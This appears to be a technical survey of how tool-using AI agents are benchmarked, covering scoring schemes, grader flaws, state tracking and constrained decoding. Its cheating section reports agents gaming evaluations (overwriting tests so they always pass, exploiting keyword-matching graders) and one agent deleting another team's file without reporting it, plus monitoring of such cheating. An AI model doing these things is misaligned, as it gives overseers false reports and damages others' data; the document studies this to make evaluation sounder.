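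Unlike the score in τ-bench, milestone scoring gives partial credit. Suppose the two-orders task had four milestones of equal weight: list the orders, cancel `W-107`, refund the right amount to the right card, and return the correct record. An agent that listed the orders, cancelled `W-107` and then stopped would score 0.5, while end-state grading would give it 0. The customer would have neither the order nor the money, so 0.5 is a poor measure of success, but it is more useful for finding out how far the agent got.

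Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. If $S_{-}$ is the similarity between the run and the minefields, the final score is

$$S = S_{+} \times \mathbb{1}[S_{-} = 0],$$

so any match with a minefield reduces the score to zero. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent cannot complete. In one, the agent needed the current time but had no tool that supplied it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times, which was the forbidden call.

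Both lists contain only what the evaluator anticipated, so the changed address passes unless somebody thought to forbid it. A milestone can match at any point in the run, so an agent could send the right message, delete it and still get credit unless another rule covers the deletion. Needless lookups don't affect the score, though Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately by counting turns. Their results date from the time of GPT-4o and are of little use for judging current agents, but the grading scheme doesn't depend on the model.

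### Matching the calls, and the objection to it

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the agent used its tools correctly. The agent may know the answer from training, or reach it after calling the wrong tool. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai et al., 2025) therefore scores the calls themselves. The benchmark has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools from real services. In its parallel tasks, the calls are independent, as when a traveller needs both a flight and a hotel. In its sequential tasks, one tool's output supplies an argument for the next.

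He et al. report several scores for each model. Exact match requires the agent to call the same tools as the reference and ignores the arguments. The reference is an unordered set for parallel tasks and a chain for sequential ones, so order matters only where one call depends on another. Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the agent called. Usage compares the arguments with those in the reference. A judge model rates how well the calls could satisfy the request and checks the final answer.

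Separate scores help to locate an error. If inclusion is high and usage is low, the agent is choosing the right tools but giving them the wrong arguments. However, all extra calls count the same in these scores. In the two-orders example, either an extra lookup or an unrequested change of address would break an exact match but leave inclusion at 100%.

Each parallel task comes in two versions, a simple one with explicit instructions and a hard one that only implies what the user wants. On the simple version, Claude 4 matched the reference tools in 85% of tasks. With ReAct and a search for suitable tools before every step, it reached 93%, so the simple versions were already close to saturation in 2025, but the hard versions were not. The table gives four models' results on the hard versions without ReAct.

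| Model | Exact match | Inclusion | Final answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |

GPT-5 mini gave an acceptable answer without matching the reference tools on at least 22.5% of the hard tasks, but many of these runs were probably not good alternatives. The judge model, which rated the calls on their merits, gave GPT-5 mini an average of only 1.7 out of 10, which suggests that the model often reached the answer in spite of its calls. The 22.5% figure is therefore weaker support than it seems for the usual objection to strict matching, that it penalizes valid alternatives.

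He and colleagues also removed tools whose functions overlapped, so that each step would have one right tool, which made valid alternatives unusually rare. Most real tool sets have more overlap. The comparison with annotated paths may partly explain GPT-5's low score on WildToolBench. Strict matching is reasonable when the evaluator has designed a task to have one route, or when a particular step is compulsory, such as checking a customer's identity. In other cases, it partly measures how closely an agent's approach resembles that of whoever wrote the reference.

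### What a correct final state can hide

CAREFUL-Bench, which Kovalenko and Redchych published in November 2026, keeps BFCL's tasks and official check, then examines the calls for a few kinds of harm. As they point out, BFCL's checker never counts surplus calls, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that leaves the file alone.

To score calls by their effects, Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of BFCL's 128 functions in the simulated services and compared the data before and after. They classed the 79 functions that never changed anything as reads and the other 49 as writes. They also repeated each write with an identical call. For 16 writes, the second call changed the data again, so accidentally repeating one of these can do damage.

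Whether a write is destructive is a matter of judgment. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if nobody can undo its effect or if it affects someone other than the user. Overwriting a file and booking a flight both count, for example. They and two Claude models labelled the functions independently. The four agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 on the writes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed about cases such as removing an empty folder or filing a support ticket. A function counts as destructive if any of the four labelled it so, which makes 24 of the 49 writes destructive.

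With these labels, Kovalenko and Redchych found that the reference solution takes a destructive action in 322 of the 734 turns in BFCL's base category, and that none of these solutions includes a request for the user's confirmation first. A model that does ask fails the turn, because BFCL's scripted user never answers. Other categories reward a model for asking about missing information, but no category rewards it for asking permission.

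BFCL can't measure whether a model asks before it acts, and it penalizes models that do. That doesn't necessarily mean 44% of the reference turns are reckless. BFCL's users state every detail in the request, and a person who has just asked an agent to delete a particular file may not want to confirm it. The definition is also broad enough to include posting a message and pressing a car's brake pedal.

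The replay scorer works on the logs of runs that have already taken place, so nobody has to pay for the model again. It executes the logged calls one at a time in a fresh copy of the services and records the state after each. It does the same with the reference calls and compares the two turn by turn. It then counts:

- destructive calls that the reference does not contain;
- repeats of a successful write that takes effect again each time;
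- repeated reads with no change of state in between;
- calls that returned an error.

A conversation passes the new test if it passes BFCL's own check and contains neither of the first two items. Surplus reads are recorded but don't cause a failure. In the two-orders example, the early refund and the second listing of the orders would both pass. An agent that changed the address and then changed it back would fail, even though the final state is correct.

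Kovalenko and Redchych re-scored 11 open models and two Claude models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Base category, official | Base category, re-scored | Four-category mean, official | Four-category mean, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
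| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 41.4% | 36.1% |

The official scores show that these models have not saturated BFCL's multi-turn part. Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 to spend on models available only through a paid service, and did not run the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so it is unclear whether the strongest models saturate it.

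Re-scoring barely changed the ranking of the open models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on the base category, but it did change the gaps between their scores. Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost 14.5 points on that category, and its lead over Qwen3-8B shrank from 25 points to 16. It also fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, having made 48 surplus destructive calls compared with Sonnet's 17. Sonnet now leads by 13 conversations out of 200 on the base category, which could be due to chance, but it also leads in the other three categories.

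Surplus destructive calls were most common when the model lacked a function it needed. One BFCL category withholds a function for part of the conversation, and the model should make no call until that function is provided. Models often called a different, destructive function instead. xLAM-2-3B did this 129 times, and its score in that category fell from 57.5% to 36.0%.

The rankings hardly change whichever of the four annotators' labels the scorer uses, although Claude Haiku 5.5's count of surplus destructive calls ranges from 70 to 201. The scorer's reliance on a reference is a more serious limitation. If the reference moves a file and the model copies it and deletes the original, the scorer counts the deletion as surplus. The objection that references penalize valid alternatives therefore applies here too, but only to destructive calls and repeated writes.

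Kovalenko and Redchych then tried to make asking worthwhile by adding a scripted user. This user says yes when the model proposes a destructive action that the reference contains, and no when the only destructive actions it proposes are not in the reference. If the model asks for clarification, the user restates the request. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average, passing 84 conversations it had failed before and failing 49 it had passed. None of the other seven models they ran on all four categories improved significantly.

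Even Haiku gained mainly because it got answers to its clarifying questions. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with every such call confirmed. When Kovalenko and Redchych labeled each function in the tool descriptions as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the eight models they tested. They did not instruct the models to use the labels, so a direct instruction might work better.

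### Errors in the graders

Even a good success rule can give wrong results if the benchmark applies it badly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular benchmarks for tasks that can be solved without the ability they are meant to measure, or can't be solved at all, and for graders that accept wrong results or reject right ones. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed grading.

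In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks ask for something the agent can't grant, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks and so scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent's 35%. A pass on such a task could mean that the agent read the policy and refused, or that it failed before it did anything.

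Zhu and colleagues found another flaw in the output check. For 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the required output is text taken directly from the database. The grader only checks whether that text appears somewhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that copies the whole database into its reply passes.

They recommend three precautions for end-state grading. The list of acceptable final states should include every state that a successful run could produce. The comparison should include data that the agent should leave unchanged, such as the address in the two-orders example. The correct state should also be complicated enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident or inaction. For tasks where the right response is to change nothing, it would help to require an explanation in the closing message and to publish the score of an agent that does nothing.

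Grading is also unreliable when it checks for a sign of success that an agent can produce without completing the task. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent uses a `SLEEP` command to make the database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader looked for the word `SLEEP` in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even where it had no effect. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the measured success rate by 32.5%.

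Other errors make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, and that a leading open agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 points too low. Keren and colleagues report that other researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench and corrected them in τ-bench Verified.

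A simulated user can also cause a run to fail when the agent has done nothing wrong, for example by giving it a false order number. Lu and colleagues checked 1,032 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user. When GPT-4o knew only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4% of them and departed from its instructions in 6.2%. Telling it what the user should and shouldn't know, and showing it sample conversations, reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%.

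### Passing by cheating

The most troubling flaw Zhu and colleagues found was in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files and overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced each test with one that always passes could score 100% without doing any of the work.

Agents take shortcuts of this kind without being told to. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

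These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to measure cheating, so they don't show what share of passes on τ-bench or BFCL are false. But they are a good reason to look at how an agent reached a passing state, particularly when comparing models whose rates differ this much. Faisal describes a run in which the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that only measured free space would have passed that run.

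Reading every trajectory by hand is too slow for a large evaluation, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to monitor them for cheating. An agent counts as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and labels both single actions and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

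## Keeping track of state across calls

An agent can write a valid tool call and still do the wrong thing because it is mistaken about the current state. An evaluator can detect this kind of mistake only by comparing the call with the results of earlier calls.

### Four things to track

An agent has to keep track of the facts tools have returned, the changes it has made, the changes others have made, and the instructions still in force. It could get any of these wrong in the two-orders task.

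| What the agent tracks | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Facts returned by tools | The agent refunds the default card, although the order list showed that `card_2` paid for the order |
| Its own changes | The agent forgets that it has cancelled `W-107` and cancels `W-104` as well |
| Changes made by others | The warehouse ships `W-107` after the agent has read the order list, and the agent keeps trying to cancel it |
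| Instructions still in force | The customer decides to keep the shelves after all, and the agent cancels them anyway |

Changes made by others are the only ones that don't appear in the trajectory until the agent looks. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark whose environment changes during the task, found that agents often stick to their old plan and repeat almost the same calls, for example by retrying a blocked route. Agents that adapt often fail to check whether the new arrangement meets the new conditions. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports a similar mistake at the start of a run, when agents assume that the environment is empty or has its default settings.

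### Lost information and unused information

An agent may refund the wrong card because the harness has cut the order list from its context, or because the list is still there and the agent doesn't use it. A larger memory would help only in the first case.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari et al., 2026) includes a task in which the agent stores labelled values and later has to recall them. The harness clears the context at every step and supplies only the most recent results. When the needed value was no longer among them, four models answered correctly 11.3% of the time on average. Putting the value back raised this to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%. The models therefore failed because the value was missing, not because of the prompt's length.

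An agent can have enough memory and still lose results it needs. In another task, the agent could need any of the last 16 results, and its memory had room for exactly 16. The agent scored 93.4% when its memory kept the last 16 results, but only 41.0% when it kept the most recently used ones, because it then discarded results it still needed.

One lost value can also cause many errors. In a 64-step run, Mehrotra and colleagues found 19 errors at steps with a missing input and 26 at steps where the model correctly processed an earlier wrong result. They found no independent calculation mistakes, so it would be wrong to attribute any of the 45 errors to bad arithmetic.

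In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the agent has the information. The agent receives a project plan whose steps depend on each other. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. Under the plan, the agent should perform each step once unless the user orders a redo. One version of the harness adds an accurate checklist to every message. In one run, the user brought up an insurance step the agent had already completed. The agent replied that the checklist marked the step as done, then booked it again.

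The table shows how often Qwen3-235B got through a ten-step project without a single error, with and without reasoning before each reply.

| What the harness provides | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| A direct instruction for each message, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, plus a block on forbidden bookings | 98% | 95% |

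Without reasoning, the model benefited much less from the checklist than from being told what the checklist implied. The advantage of blocking over instructions is less certain, because the main scoring rule counts a booking code as a new booking even when the agent cites it while refusing. Under a more lenient rule, the difference was no longer significant for this model. The checklist also helped a reasoning model in 15-step projects with more dependencies, raising success from 63% to 88%.

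Blocking also depends on whether the harness has the correct state. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, blocking raised Qwen3-235B's pass rate from 39% to 54%. But on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognize from free text that an action is due, it lowered a smaller model's score from 63% to 55% because the harness blocked actions that were due.

### FuncBenchGen: a hidden graph of functions

Agents usually have to work out which call comes next as well as remember earlier results. FuncBenchGen, which Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, introduced, tests both with artificial tasks of adjustable difficulty. It generates a task as follows:

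1. The evaluator chooses the number of required functions, the depth of the dependencies, and the number and type of distractors.
2. The generator builds a chain of the chosen depth that ends in a target function, then attaches the remaining required functions as sources of further inputs.
3. It adds the distractors. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function, while a disconnected one has no link to the required functions.
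4. It gives each function a random name and typed inputs and outputs, and gives each variable a random three-digit value.

The model receives the function descriptions, the starting values and the variable it has to find, but not the graph. It must infer the connections from matching types. The generator makes new tasks for every evaluation, so they can't have been in a model's training data.

Here is a small constructed example. The agent knows that A is 412 and D is 190, and has to find T.

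| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `func_kam` | A | B |
| `func_rul` | B | C |
| `func_dov` | D | E |
| `func_tep` | C and E | T |
| `func_zin` (distractor) | B | F |

The agent can start with `func_kam(412)`, which returns 305, and `func_dov(190)`, which returns 266. It then calls `func_rul(305)`, which returns 871, and finally `func_tep(871, 266)`, which returns the answer, 648. The task requires four functions and has a depth of 2, because the longest chain, from `func_kam` through `func_rul` to `func_tep`, has two links.

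Suppose the agent also calls `func_zin(305)`, gets 539, and passes that number to `func_tep` instead of 871. In FuncBenchGen, a function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number, so `func_tep` might return 127, and the agent would report it as the answer. This is a silent failure, a wrong tool result that is well formed and has no error message.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 and limited each run to twice the minimum number of calls. The table gives the success rates of three of them, averaged over all depths and distractor settings.

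| Model | 5 required functions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's success rate falls faster than it would if every call had the same chance of error. At a constant error rate per call, its 72.5% success rate with five functions would drop to 53% with ten and 28% with twenty. The larger graphs were also deeper on average, which probably explains part of the difference.

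Depth affects success even when the number of functions stays the same. With ten required functions, GPT-5 solved almost 90% of tasks at depth 1, where every other function feeds directly into the target, but less than 30% at depths 4 to 8. Its success rose slightly near the maximum depth, where the graph is close to a single chain and the agent has fewer branches to track. Connected distractors reduced success the most, while GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none.

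The models almost never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of arguments. Of GPT-5's erroneous calls, 79.6% used a variable whose value it had not yet obtained, and 20.4% used a wrong value for a variable it had already obtained. Maekawa and colleagues interpret the errors as evidence of brittle state tracking, but they classify the larger group as errors in the order of calls. An agent that calls `func_tep` before `func_rul` may have lost track of which values it has, or may never have identified `func_rul` as necessary. In one failure they published, GPT-5 never called several required functions, which looks more like a planning error than a state-tracking error.

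Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each one returned its own output plus a list of every value the agent had obtained so far, including wrong ones. The list contained nothing new, but it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five required functions and connected distractors. Many of GPT-5's failures on these tasks therefore occurred when the information it needed was already in its context. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little from the list or did slightly worse.

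### Execution when the plan is given

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning altogether. They gave models a dictionary in which each word stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each round, the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} D[k_{t,i}],$$

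where $K$ is the number of words and $D[k]$ is the number for word $k$. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 14 to −16. The model makes no tool calls, but it has to carry a value forward as an agent would. Sinha and colleagues count a round as correct if the model adds correctly to its own previous total, so an early mistake doesn't automatically spoil every later round.

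If accuracy per step is a constant $p$ and the model never corrects itself, the length at which its chance of an error-free run falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one point on a short test can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can complete, which is the "illusion" in the title.

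In practice, when Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, its accuracy on individual rounds fell as the task went on. It was almost perfect in the first round, but within 15 rounds, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that models were imitating their own mistakes. They replaced the earlier answers in the context with answers they chose, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy in round 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did, including the larger ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, including a pattern of mistakes.

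Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate in round 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Deleting older rounds from the context also helped, but that only works if the agent no longer needs anything in them. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals did not reliably fix the problem, because the checks used up context and introduced new mistakes. With reasoning, GPT-5 could process 2,176 words in a single round with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

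*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found state-tracking errors in 8.9% of steps that followed an error and 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. This correlation doesn't show that one error causes the next, since difficult steps may come in groups. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested this more directly by having a small model, Qwen3-8B, number a series of records without reasoning. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in its history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before every message corrected all 20 within two steps. But inserting irrelevant text before every record made the count fail in 20 out of 20 runs, so adding text to help an agent can also cause errors.

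In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had an agent compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent, real tool calls. The agent must carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit ruins the result. The open model gpt-oss-120b got the exact answer in 21 of 34 completed runs (62%) through one provider, which would require about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced an answer. Some of these were aborted development runs, but the true success rate is probably well below 62%. Success collapsed when the harness stopped returning the model's earlier reasoning to it. Since the tools did the arithmetic exactly, the wrong answers came from the model's bookkeeping, most often from putting the four numbers in the wrong positions.

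Reasoning models are thus much less sensitive to their own errors than the non-reasoning models Sinha and colleagues tested, but they still do worse on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that simulate 3D scenes. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The model's score fell much less when it ran in Codex. These tasks also require planning and knowledge of mechanics, so the decline can't be attributed to state tracking alone.

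State errors may also account for a fairly small share of failures in everyday work. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, classified 6.4% of failures as errors in state or updating. Missing or unassembled information accounted for 30.2%, although some of those cases may involve facts that the agent found but failed to combine.

### Writing the state down before acting

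OODA-Tool is an attempt to make an agent's picture of the state explicit. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, named it after a military decision cycle: observe, orient, decide, act. Before each action, the model goes through four stages:

1. Observe: it records the goal, the current values and their sources, the constraints, and the unfinished parts of the task.
2. Orient: it decides whether to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly, recover from a failure or stop.
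3. Decide: it chooses the tools and their order, but not the final arguments.
4. Act: it fills in the arguments or writes the reply.

A program checks each stage before the next begins. For example, if the model concludes in the second stage that information is missing, the program prevents it from choosing a tool in the third.

In one example, a user picks a museum from a list, and the next tool needs the museum's Wikidata identifier, `Q123456`. A model trained to write calls directly chose the right tool but passed `museum_001`, an identifier from the wrong field. OODA-Tool recorded which row the user had chosen, then took the right identifier from that row.

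Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on ToolDial, a collection of 11,111 tool-use conversations. OODA-Tool raised success by 6.9 percentage points for the smallest model and 4.5 for the largest, compared with training the same models to write calls directly. The gains varied widely by type of turn.

| Type of turn | Gain at 1.7 billion parameters | Gain at 14 billion |
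|---|---|---|
| Long history | 16.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Missing information | 15.9 | 3.6 |
| Change of state | 14.7 | 3.4 |
| Parallel calls | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Models are weak at parallel calls because the difficulty comes after they have understood the state. If the customer in the two-orders example wanted to cancel both orders, the agent would have to issue two refunds and match each order with its own card and amount. Even with an accurate record of the conversation, the agent could leave out one call or swap the cards.

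Much of the gain seems to come from simply dividing the work. With 14 billion parameters, OODA-Tool succeeded on 94.9% of turns, while an earlier design by Shen and colleagues, which gives planning, calling and summarizing to separate models, reached 93.9%. OODA-Tool took 2.36 times as long as direct calling in a test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Success on individual turns did not carry over to long interactive tasks. With no further training, the largest version scored 1.85% on BFCL's multi-turn part, compared with 0.60% for direct calling.

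A model can reconstruct the state correctly and still take an action that contradicts it. Guo and colleagues found that this happened in 3.9% of turns where the model had reconstructed the relevant state and chosen the right kind of response, and in 10.7% when they merged the last two stages.

*StateAlign* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning to take the state into account. With Qwen3-8B on BFCL, the agent failed 6.8% of the turns that required several calls by stopping too early, compared with 9.9% and 9.2% for two other training methods.

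### What shorter instructions leave out

Developers often shorten an agent's standing instructions to save tokens, and may remove a rule that the agent needs much later in the run. Hou and Yang (2026), in *Control Under Compression*, measured how much this hurts performance. They took nine sets of instructions, averaging about 1,450 tokens, and shortened each by several methods. Three Qwen models then attempted 225 tasks in simulated environments, with the tools unchanged. With the full instructions, the agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs.

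| Method of shortening | 75% kept | 50% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whole sections, by priority | 92.4% | 67.9% | 47.0% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| Select individual obligations, by risk | 80.4% | 49.5% | 39.0% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Have a model rewrite the text | 92.7% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| Cut off the end | 55.4% | 22.1% | 16.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the methods removed a quarter of the text with almost no drop in successes. When less text remained, the choice of what to keep mattered a great deal. At 35%, keeping whole sections and rewriting both left about 503 tokens, but keeping whole sections led to more than twice as many successes.

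Hou and Yang sort the obligations in such instructions into six types, each with its own risk if someone deletes it:

- Rules about when a tool applies: the agent may choose the wrong tool.
- Rules about arguments: it may send an invalid or wrong value, such as 64.10 where the shop expects 6410 cents.
- Policies: it may take a forbidden action.
- Planning rules: it may skip or repeat steps.
- Output rules: it may write a reply that the harness can't read.
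- Recovery rules: it may give up after a tool error.

The visible error often doesn't reveal the rule missing from the instructions. Of the 9,992 failed runs, 79.7% failed during tool execution and 20.0% failed because the harness could not parse the model's output. A developer who saw only those errors might blame the tool or the model instead of the deleted rule.

The results don't establish a best method for every agent. At 35%, selecting obligations beat rewriting by 84 points on the instructions for incident triage but lost by 23 points on the instructions for delegating access. With only nine sets of instructions, the average difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

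## Writing tool calls as JSON or as code

Most agents write their tool calls in JSON, but many harnesses now also let the model write a program that calls the tools. The choice affects which mistakes an agent makes and how many tokens it uses. A badly written call harms the agent's performance more in some harnesses than in others.

### Four requirements on a call

A tool call must be parseable by the harness, fit the tool's schema, contain the right values, and suit the current state of the environment. A call can meet some of these requirements and fail the next. The table shows four versions of the refund call in the two-orders example, where the agent should return 6410 cents to `card_2`.

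| Requirement | A call that fails it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | `{"order_id": "W-107", "card_id": "card_2", "amount_cents": 6410` | The closing brace is missing |
| It fits the schema | `{"order_id": "W-107", "card_id": "card_2", "amount_cents": "64.10"}` | The amount is text, not a whole number |
| Its values are right | `{"order_id": "W-107", "card_id": "card_2", "amount_cents": 6409}` | The refund is one cent short |
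| It suits the state | `{"order_id": "W-107", "card_id": "card_2", "amount_cents": 6410}` | The agent has already made this refund |

The call for 6409 cents meets the first two requirements, because it is valid JSON and 6409 is a whole number, but it fails the third. The schema can't rule it out, because whoever wrote the schema didn't know what the order would cost. The last call is identical to the correct one, so the only mistake is in state tracking.

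In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward that follows similar steps. A call earns a third of the credit for naming a real tool, a third for having the required arguments with the right types, and a third for running without an error in a simulated service. Running the call catches some calls that don't suit the service's state, such as a transfer from an account with too little money. It wouldn't catch the refund of 6409 cents, which would run without an error. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore score argument values separately, against a reference.

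A schema also leaves some conventions open. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a support-ticket tool whose schema defines the due date as text but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

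### Constraining output to a format

A harness can ask for a format in the prompt, or it can enforce the format while the model generates, which is called constrained decoding. The software first turns the schema into rules that determine which tokens may follow any partial output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software sets the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly shortened,

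$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is the output so far, $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to them.

This guarantees the first two requirements, as long as the rules cover the whole schema and the model finishes before it reaches a length limit. It does not guarantee the other two. Suppose a model is about to write `"64.10"` as the amount. The software blocks the quotation mark and later the decimal point. The model may then write 6410, but it may also stop after 64 and refund 64 cents. In that case, the constraint has turned an error the harness would have caught into one it can't detect.

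Nguyen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, constraining the answer can't make the correct one less likely. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer. Multiplying the formula over all its tokens gives

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, that the prompt is the same in both cases, and that the model has already done the same reasoning. It also treats the correct answer as one exact string. Agents often violate these last two assumptions.

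### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions can harm reasoning but improve accuracy on classification tasks. They found that constrained decoding harmed reasoning the most, and that parsing errors were not the main cause of the harm. According to Nguyen and colleagues, dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, objected, also in 2024, that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained output was unfair.

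Having to answer in JSON could make a model do worse because the prompt asks it to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time, or because the software blocks tokens that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated these effects by using the same prompts with and without enforcement on mathematics, science and logic problems. For six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered in free text and then formatted the answer.

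The scores of three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, barely fell when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem instead of a solution. This problem did not occur with JSON.

The scoring in this experiment favoured free output. If an answer didn't parse, Lee and colleagues extracted it by other means and gave credit for it, whereas an agent's harness might have rejected it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, which had little effect on their scores but would help an agent a great deal. The 1.6-point loss therefore probably overstates how much enforcement would hurt an agent's performance.

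Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same, and reached a more favourable conclusion about constraining output. In one test, a model reasoned in free text about joining the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the answer. Constraining the second model's output raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% when Qwen3.5-9B did the reasoning, and from 60.7% to 66.1% when Qwen3-1.7B did.

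The two sets of results are compatible. Many open models do worse when they have to reason inside a format, but enforcing a format on a finished answer does little harm and can help. An agent that reasons freely before each call should therefore avoid most of the loss. However, neither experiment included tool calls, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calling. When an agent chooses a tool, a format constraint can also affect which action it takes.

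### Constraints on tool-using models

Constraints give limited help in writing a call that the agent ought to make. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests on BFCL in which a Llama and a Mistral model already wrote valid calls every time, and adding a constraint did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5, so about two thirds of the calls it made valid were probably still wrong.

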